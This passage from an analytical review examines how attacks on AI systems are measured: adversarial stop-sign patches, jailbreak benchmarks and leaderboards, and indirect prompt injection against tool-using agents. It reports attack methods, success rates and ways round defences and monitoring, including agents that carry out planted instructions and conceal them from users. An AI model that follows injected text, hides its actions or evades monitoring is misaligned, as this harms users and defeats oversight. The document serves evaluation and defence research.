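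Wang's group photographed the printed hiding attacks outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and used a version of this formula to estimate what a car with such a memory would do. In this experiment the attacker knew the model completely:

| Attack | Average success on single images | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, from Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
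| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formula treats the stretches as independent, but successive views of a sign are alike, so successes probably cluster and the true figures may be higher. This matters little for RP2, which hid the sign in only 10 per cent of images taken from 5 to 10 metres away.

Speed matters more because it changes the number of stretches. The study's formula for that number is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store the sign. With d = 30 metres and t = 1 second, a car has about 2.2 stretches at 30 mph and about 13.4 at 5 mph. An attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in each stretch would then hide the sign in 79 per cent of approaches at 30 mph, but in only 24 per cent at 5 mph. The slow driving on the car park roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than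 they would be on a road.

Memory also can't explain all of the attacks' failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' software and the public stand-ins probably explain much of the rest, but the manufacturers keep that software secret.

Memory makes fake signs more likely to fool the system. SIB also describes a fake stop sign, which succeeded less often than the paper's hiding attack on single images. With memory included, the fake sign's estimated success was 87.6 per cent when the attacker knew the model and 64.2 per cent on average against six other models, compared with 45.1 and 12.4 per cent for hiding. These estimates come from research models, as Wang's group did not test fake signs on the four cars.

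### From the detector to the brakes

A missed sign does harm only if it changes how the car behaves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang and others, 2023), in which attacks causing more than 70 per cent misdetection could still have no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react.

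Later experiments have also produced mixed results. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues altered the surface of a stop sign in the CARLA driving simulator and delayed the car's automatic braking. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried the adversarial patches. In several cases the model often reported a stop sign where there were only pedestrians, yet the vehicle did not stop. However, pedestrians can keep pace with a slow vehicle, so their patches can stay in view longer than a sticker on a post.

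*AdROD* (2026), a study of a defence for detectors, shows why timing matters. The researchers put a printed patch on a stop sign and drove towards it from 20 metres away. An undefended YOLO didn't start to miss the sign until frame 126, when the car was closer. By then, a car that stores the signs it detects would probably have recorded this one.

Much of the research still doesn't test attacks on actual vehicles. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested its sign patches on academic models, using A4 prints photographed from as close as half a metre. This set-up is similar to the one Lu and colleagues used eight years earlier, and it reveals little about what a moving car would do.

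### Which attackers the channel stops

The argument that the channel protects against attacks is strongest for fine patterns fitted to a stored image. Kurakin and colleagues compared the same images before and after photography, and most of the attacks aimed at the least likely label failed in the photographs. The 28 failed combinations on commercial cars support the broader claim that even an attack prepared for distance and light often fails against a system its designer has never seen.

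The turtle and the stickers are the clearest evidence that an attacker can plan for the channel, although in both cases the attackers had full access to the classifier. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack that did not require knowledge of the target's inner workings. The attackers varied their signs at random while designing them, and the signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully designed ones.

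Wang's results fit both readings, depending on what the attacker can do beforehand. Someone who picks a published attack and a car at random has the 6.67 per cent chance of success. Someone who can rent the cars and try all six signs on each would find one that works every time for one of the five pairs of car and sign. The study tested only static attacks, so it doesn't show how many more pairs would be vulnerable if the attacker redesigned the sign after each failure. Such an attacker could also use the car's memory by switching to fake signs.

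An attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign has easier options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and that wind sometimes knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing signs. Testing the whole car at a junction with a missing stop sign would cover all these cases, as well as an attack that successfully hides the sign from the car, but fake signs would need a separate test.

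## Chat models tested with prepared text prompts

The attacker of a chat model is often a user who types a jailbreak, an input written to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. It might wrap the request in a story or disguise its wording. Honest users also type to the model, so testing it with a file of jailbreaks looks much closer to real use than testing a sign detector with stored pictures. How close it comes depends on how often the attacker can try again and how much of the model's input they control, since the typed message is only part of it.

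### One prompt and one answer

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can send a model one text prompt and read one answer. They built the test for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and ran it on three fairly small and five larger open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The researchers began with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They sent each request to every model, first in plain form and then rewritten with known kinds of jailbreak. They built twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because of a limitation in their automated judge. They keep the attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train models to pass the test.

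The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to rewritten requests.

Across all eight models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The attack success rate alone would overstate the jailbreak's effect, because some requests get unsafe answers without any attack.

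The gap varied widely between categories:

| Category | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Maple and colleagues' explanation is that models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so a jailbreak has more refusals to undo. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that these two categories were the safest. The rates for plain requests come from small samples, though. A rate of 1.56 per cent is three answers out of 192, from 24 requests put to each of eight models.

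Some attacks worked much better than others. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7 per cent of the time, and structured formats 32.8 per cent. Four other kinds of attack succeeded 12.0 to 14.9 per cent of the time, little more than the plain requests. As with masks and photographs in face verification, the average depends on the mix of attacks the testers used, and a real attacker would choose the kind that works best.

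Neither overall rate estimates how often harmful requests succeed in general. The researchers picked requests that at least two of twelve screening models answered unsafely, favouring those that most of the others answered safely. They also chose each attack's settings by testing them on three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight in the benchmark. They acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

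The judge's mistakes are harder to allow for. Maple and colleagues report that it passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because they would produce an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent even for a perfectly safe model, and the measured rates are far lower. The error rates probably come from the answers that people labelled to calibrate the judge, which may have included fewer plain refusals. Readers therefore cannot use them to correct the 11.08 and 18.65 per cent. Part of the gap between those two figures could also come from the judge's errors, because answers to rewritten prompts are harder to judge and it may wrongly flag more of them.

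### Models that scored better under attack

Three of the five larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. The average gap was about 21 points for the three small models, which implies an average close to zero for the larger ones.

One possible reason is that the model has learned to refuse anything written in the style of a jailbreak, which blocks the attack but may also block harmless requests. Another is that the rewriting garbles the request so badly that the model can't understand it and gives a harmless answer, much as a camera can destroy a fine pattern on a sign. The judge may also fail to decode a harmful answer in an unusual format, or the result may depend on the generation settings.

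Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Larger models are usually better at following garbled instructions, so it seems less likely that these three failed to understand them. But a model that understands the instructions can still answer in a format that the judge scores incorrectly. Sending harmless requests in the same jailbreak styles would help, because a model that refused those too would be reacting to the style. Maple and colleagues say they may separate the two kinds of refusal in future work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

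A model with a negative gap can still be easy to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area it tested. Its requests and attacks differed from those of MLCommons, so the results aren't directly comparable, but both can be true. Suppose a model answers 10 per cent of plain requests unsafely, ten attacks each lower that to 5 per cent, and an eleventh raises it to 50 per cent. The average under attack is 9.1 per cent, so the gap is negative, but anyone who knows the eleventh attack succeeds half the time.

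### What the user of an app can change

MLCommons' threat model suits someone who uses a model through another company's website. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has far more control. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that realistic attacks on such a model should include retraining it, which generally breaks its safeguards within a few rounds. Maple and colleagues chose open-weight models so they could keep the test prompts private and avoid commercial services whose terms may forbid this kind of testing.

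In July 2026, FAR.AI tested closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, divide a model's input into five layers that an attack can use. A developer who reaches the model through an API, an interface for other programs, normally controls all five. Someone using a chat app controls fewer, although apps differ:

| Input layer | What it contains | User of a chat app | Developer using the API |
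|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, which the model trusts more than the user's | The company writes it; the user can sometimes add preferences | Writes it |
| Message history | Earlier messages and answers | Builds up from the real conversation | Supplies it, and can include exchanges that never happened |
| User prompt | The current request | Writes it | Writes it |
| Tools | Descriptions of tools the model can use, and the results they return | The app provides them; the user can sometimes connect more | Defines them and supplies the results |
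| Follow-ups | Messages sent after the model's answer | Writes them | Writes them |

Developers can therefore use a jailbreak that depends on an invented message history, but people typing into an app usually can't. Conversely, Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can give attackers an opening, and an API test without that memory would miss it.

Timm and colleagues tested models only through APIs. They describe building blocks for attacks on several layers, including the system prompt and message history, but by their account they sent each attack as a single user message, sometimes with fixed follow-ups. They don't break down the results by layer, so it is unclear how many of their successful attacks would work for an ordinary app user, who may also face different filters.

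The same problem arises with attacks that a program generates. These can contain control markers that chat software would filter out, so nobody could send them through a normal chat window. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that widely used attack software often failed to exclude such inputs. They recommend that the software keep each attack as text a user could send.

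Beyer and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on the parts of the prompt the user doesn't write. They ran one automated attack on a small Llama model from Meta under several reasonable set-ups. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time with Meta's recommended format and 47 per cent without a system message. Other small changes, such as a different conversation template, gave results between 71 and 85 per cent. A developer who tests a model without the system prompt its customers will get may therefore be testing something that behaves quite differently from the product.

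### Counting and pricing jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues looked for jailbreaks that an attacker could reuse. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75 per cent of the 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. They built 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried those that worked at least half the time on 24 more. They ran only the attacks that passed this second round on all 72.

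| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. It looks low when many of the jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, and a real attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would pay to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak. Roughly,

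cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The full calculation also allows for near-copies. By this method, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok in four of the domains and $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok's cyber safeguards could be broken for $24, whereas the careful attacker's cost in that domain is $206. The lower figure appears to be an average. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the real price of an attack.

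The $14,000 figure depends on how much testing was done as well as how strong the safeguards are. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. If another 1,000 also failed, that limit would halve and the minimum cost would rise, even though the model was the same.

The random search found no universal jailbreak in the biological domain for any of these four models, but the automated judge may have missed some. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6 per cent of real successes overall and 33 per cent in biology. If it also missed a third of successes during the search, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. The miss rate may well have been lower for strong jailbreaks, because the labelled sample deliberately included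 many failed attempts. The results for Claude and GPT are more convincing, because people checked 100 randomly chosen answers from an earlier model in each family and found no successful jailbreaks.

In their limitations section, Timm and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagreed about how harmful some of the chemical and explosives requests were. They also did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a specific and relevant answer could count as a success even if its instructions would not have worked. They cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less accurate, and add that inaccuracy is unlikely to explain such large differences between models.

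The leaderboard's biggest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the model's answers and changes the attack in response. Running them against every model and request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues left them for later editions. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, which are the ones with no failures on the leaderboard. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks succeeded 0 per cent of the time against a safeguard pipeline, but an attack built in stages succeeded 71 per cent of the time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described how a team had found and helped to fix several attacks on safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic.

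### Long conversations and many accounts

A model can also behave differently over a longer conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate rose from 2.19 per cent with single messages to 11.16 per cent in conversations, and GPT-5.4's rose from 2.74 to 24.68 per cent. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 rose by more than 54 percentage points, while all three versions of Amazon's Nova failed less often in conversations. A single-message test can therefore rank models wrongly for a chatbot that people talk to at length. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode lowered its failure rate in conversations by almost 45 points, and an app's users may not know whether that mode is on.

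Newer models can have low failure rates and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers both single messages and conversations, puts the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at 1.4 per cent per attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that fails once may keep failing, but an attacker can also learn from the failures.

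The outcome of 50 attempts depends on more than the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a model, the product built on it, and the system, which also includes the users, the company's staff and its monitoring. They argue that researchers should not assume an attacker has unlimited attempts against a hosted model, because the company can ban the attacker or fix the weakness. If a few people make most of the harmful requests and the damage builds up gradually, banning them can prevent much of it even when the model sometimes fails. Bans help much less when one useful answer could lead to a catastrophe.

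FAR.AI's results can be used to estimate how many harmful requests an attacker might have to risk sending. About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok in at least one domain. Trying each attack with eight requests in each of five domains takes 40 requests, so someone searching at random would send about 640 before expecting to find an attack that worked. Against Gemini, the figure is about 2,200. Most of the expert's attacks worked against Grok, so an equally skilled attacker would need only about 50 requests. Against Gemini, that attacker would need about 90.

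Suppose the company has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each harmful request and bans the account when it does. The expert would send 50 requests without being banned about 61 per cent of the time, while the random searcher would send 640 without being banned less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the searcher divided the 640 requests among 20 accounts, about 14 would avoid a ban. Monitoring therefore stops unskilled attackers better than skilled ones, but only if the company can tell that several accounts belong to the same person. Wang and colleagues call for more research on detecting malicious users and linking their accounts.

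Neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI measured these defences. FAR.AI acknowledges in its announcement that someone who tries one model after another may "make enough noise for security people to catch them". But no single company sees all those attempts, and someone running an open-weight model on a private computer has no account to ban.

Documented misuse also goes beyond single questions. Timm and colleagues cite cases of people who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and a study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses such models in combat and daily operations. They also cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic says it disrupted an espionage campaign that used AI to carry out cyberattacks. A score for isolated prompts can't show how soon a company would notice such a campaign, or how much the attackers would achieve before it did.

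Monitoring needs its own tests, and Wang and colleagues suggest that testers try to complete a harmful task without the monitor noticing. They also warn against relying too much on any attack success rate. A team that finds a jailbreak on its first try and stops would report a 100 per cent success rate. If it then tried 99 more that failed, it would report 1 per cent, even though the model's weakness had not changed.

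### Requests in other languages

Users can choose which language to write in, whether they use an app or an API. The small multilingual test described earlier found no unsafe answers in English and 35 in five other languages. Gaikwad uses it as an example of a "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the people a test's designers had in mind and the people who use the system. Most standard tests are in English and reflect the concerns of developers in a few countries. Automated testing can search more thoroughly for a given list of harms, but Gaikwad argues that it won't find harms the list leaves out.

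The model, a small version of Llama, gave five to eight unsafe answers to the 75 requests in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. When requests came with extra context, 24 of 125 answers were unsafe, compared with 11 of 250 for the other requests. Gaikwad had also tried requests for copyrighted text but left them out, because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Counting those failures as refusals would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English.

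Gaikwad calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tests if the real rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they came from the same 75 requests in five translations. If the same seven requests had failed in every language, counting each request once would give 7 of 75 against 0 of 75, a difference that would still arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

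The accuracy of the judge is a bigger worry. No Yoruba speaker checked the answers it flagged in that language. If the judge wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of safe answers in the other languages and none in English, that error would account for the whole difference. Gaikwad regards the measured rates as a lower bound, because machine translation loses slang and local references that can make requests more dangerous. That is plausible, but the judge may still have inflated the rates by flagging safe answers. Speakers of each language could settle the question for this model by reading the 35 flagged answers.

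## Agents that read text written by strangers

An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as a browser, an inbox or a command line to carry out tasks. A jailbreak comes from the user, but an agent also reads text written by strangers. Any of them can plant an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction meant for the agent, in a web page, email, file or tool result without the user knowing.

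### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which of three local bakeries opens earliest. The model requests the first bakery's web page, and the software around the model fetches it and adds its text to the model's input, below the developer's instructions and the user's question. At the bottom of the page, the baker has written that AI assistants should end their answers with the word "pineapple". If the assistant does so, the injection has worked.

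A stranger's instruction can work because the model receives everything as one stretch of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A malicious baker could have asked for the woman's calendar, and an agent with access to her email could have sent it.

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests from its user are a poor measure of this risk, because planted instructions often call for ordinary actions. In one test scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The request is harmful only because the user didn't make it. Refusal training may still help when the planted instruction looks dangerous in itself. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded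 when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing somebody an authentication code.

Several things have to happen before planted text does any damage:

chance of harm = chance that the agent reads the text × chance that the model follows it × chance that the agent's permissions allow the action × chance that nobody stops it in time.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Most tests put the planted text where the agent is sure to read it, so the first probability is 1.

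### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, simulates an office with email and calendars, the workplace chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It began with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 test cases. Each case plants the attacker's instructions where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated environment, for example for whether money has moved. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

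This is much closer to real use than giving a filter a file of emails, because the agent must choose tools over several steps. But the attacks were fixed in advance. The main one was a general-purpose message telling the agent to do another task first. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time when it named both the model and the user correctly, and about 23 per cent when it got either name wrong. In the Slack environment, 92 per cent of attacks succeeded, but no attack achieved one of the travel goals, which required two unrelated actions.

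A low score did not always mean an agent was safe. Weaker models were often harder to attack, probably because they accepted the attacker's task and then failed to complete it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this in AgentDojo, which now has more than 900 combinations of task and goal. Testers can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether it can complete it.

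Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a developer can easily build a defence against any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks to the first set.

### Stronger attacks and repeated attempts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025. The model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

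CAISI then worked with testers from Britain's AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about what the agent was doing.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times for five attacker goals. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, each attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others succeeded within a few attempts.

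The 57 per cent average also combined very different kinds of harm. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both highly damaging and often successful, but the average does not show this.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences had looked effective mainly because nobody had attacked them seriously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team tailored its attacks to each defence, using methods that included automated search and human testers. Against most of the 12, more than 90 per cent of attacks succeeded.

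Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model separate the user's request from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive search.

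Separate detectors did little better. The search got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90 per cent of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that the planted text causes in both runs. The search got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without details of how it worked and 95 per cent of the time with them.

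These attackers had advantages that a stranger with a web page normally lacks. They had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they saw how confident the detector was after each attempt. But anyone can download some of these detectors and practise on a private computer before planting an attack. The measured rates therefore apply to well-prepared attackers and don't predict how many of the hostile emails reaching a company this year would succeed.

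Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. A developer who relies only on automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. To succeed, an attack had to cause that action without the agent's final answer giving the user any sign of what had happened.

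CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded 8,648 times in total, and success rates by model ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The success rate is much higher when calculated per submission or per scenario instead of per attempt. Participants could try an attack and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Successes made up 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Only 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent. Someone deciding whether to let the agent handle invoices would want to know the per-scenario figure as well.

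The rates were also lower because an attack counted only if the agent concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16 per cent of the time and concealed it in roughly half of those cases. Actions the agent doesn't conceal can still do harm, such as a payment to a thief that it mentions only afterwards.

Participants in the competition knew more about the conversation and the tools than real attackers would, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. But the rates average over everyone who took part, including people still learning, and a skilled attacker could do better. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the models did not become harder to break as the competition went on.

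Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools such as email or shopping services, at 4.82 per cent, compared with 3.13 per cent for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.51 per cent for coding agents. Not every model followed this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2 per cent when it operated a computer and 8.9 per cent when it used tools. Participants chose what to attack, so some of these differences may come from where they put their effort.

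The researchers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models can therefore give a strong model a nearly perfect score and reveal very little about it.

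### The same words through another entry point

AgentDojo places hostile text in the results that tools return, but an agent also reads a description of each tool. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same planted text in either the tool results or the tool descriptions and ran both versions on 13 models.

Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker's text 8.8 per cent of the time when it came in a tool's result and 74.6 per cent when it came in a tool's description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9 per cent for results and 6.8 per cent for descriptions. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attempts through tool results, but on average 29.4 per cent of attempts through descriptions succeeded. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on the entry point.

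For the median model, the worse of the two entry points was only 1.4 percentage points worse than tool results. The average difference was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Sakib and colleagues tested mainly one style of planted text, and another style might produce a different order.

The choice of entry point affected the defences too. The researchers tried three of them with three models on the banking tasks:

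| Defence | Success through tool results | Success through tool descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking off outside text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request appears to help in the first column but not in the second. Restricting the tools stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

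The second column matters more when outsiders supply the tools. Anyone can send an email, but only the people who write or distribute a tool control its description. A bank that builds all its own tools is therefore less exposed to attacks through tool descriptions than someone who installs extensions from the internet.

### The software around the model

The program that connects a model to its tools, stores its memory and enforces its permissions is called a harness. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested models inside three of them, with 128 simulated jobs that each contained a planted instruction. The attacks reached the agent through set-up guides, extensions, stored memories and incident records as well as through ordinary web pages and messages. For the four models that ran in all three harnesses, the success rates were:

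| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot but not in the other two harnesses, and its rate in OpenClaw was more than four times its rate in Nanobot. A buyer would learn very little from a GLM-5.2 score that didn't specify the harness. GPT-5.4 judged all the runs from their records, so its mistakes could account for some of the smaller differences.

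All three harnesses were most vulnerable while the agent was setting them up. Bai and colleagues attribute this to attacks that change a security setting during work the user requested. If someone asks an agent to follow an installation guide, an instruction to loosen a permission looks like part of the job.

Identifying a risk did not always stop the attack. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2 per cent of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7 per cent, so at least 46.9 per cent of runs had both a identified risk and a successful attack. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw would have scored very well on a test that counted warnings.

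An agent may also save planted text as a memory or a preference and act on it in a later conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. HarnessRisk partly fills this gap by recording whether the attacker's influence remains in the agent's saved files or settings, which happened in 4 to 24 per cent of runs. But every run starts afresh, so HarnessRisk doesn't measure what a poisoned memory would do a month later.

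### What developers publish

Developers report safety test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards contain some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, the coding figures for later models from Digital Applied (2026), and the rest from The Decoder's account of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

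| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
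| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 rows are the most informative, because they vary the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards for one model. Attacks apparently could not succeed against the model as a coding agent, but an attacker who could keep trying against the graphical interface would usually succeed, even with the safeguards on.

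Comparisons between models are less reliable. Opus 4.8 had a higher attack success rate in coding than Opus 4.6, but it was not necessarily easier to fool, because Anthropic may have used stronger attacks when testing it. An overall success rate also doesn't show how many scenarios were broken. If attackers make 200 attempts at each of 100 scenarios and 0.41 per cent succeed, the 82 successes could all fall in one scenario or be spread across 82.

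The browser result for Opus 5 is impressive, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved. Still, if testers draw 129 scenarios at random and none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result also depends on how inventive the attacker was. Anthropic says it tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. It ran the attacker against the model alone, then with the old safeguards, and then with improved ones, which shows how much each layer contributes. But an attacker limited to known techniques will not find new ones, as people in a competition might.

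The summary of a system card can also give a better impression than its details. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 highlights the best result any model had achieved on Gray Swan's benchmark. Researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* object that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that the card reports this inconspicuously, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 scored better than one earlier model but worse than another on coding and computer use, so both accounts can be right.

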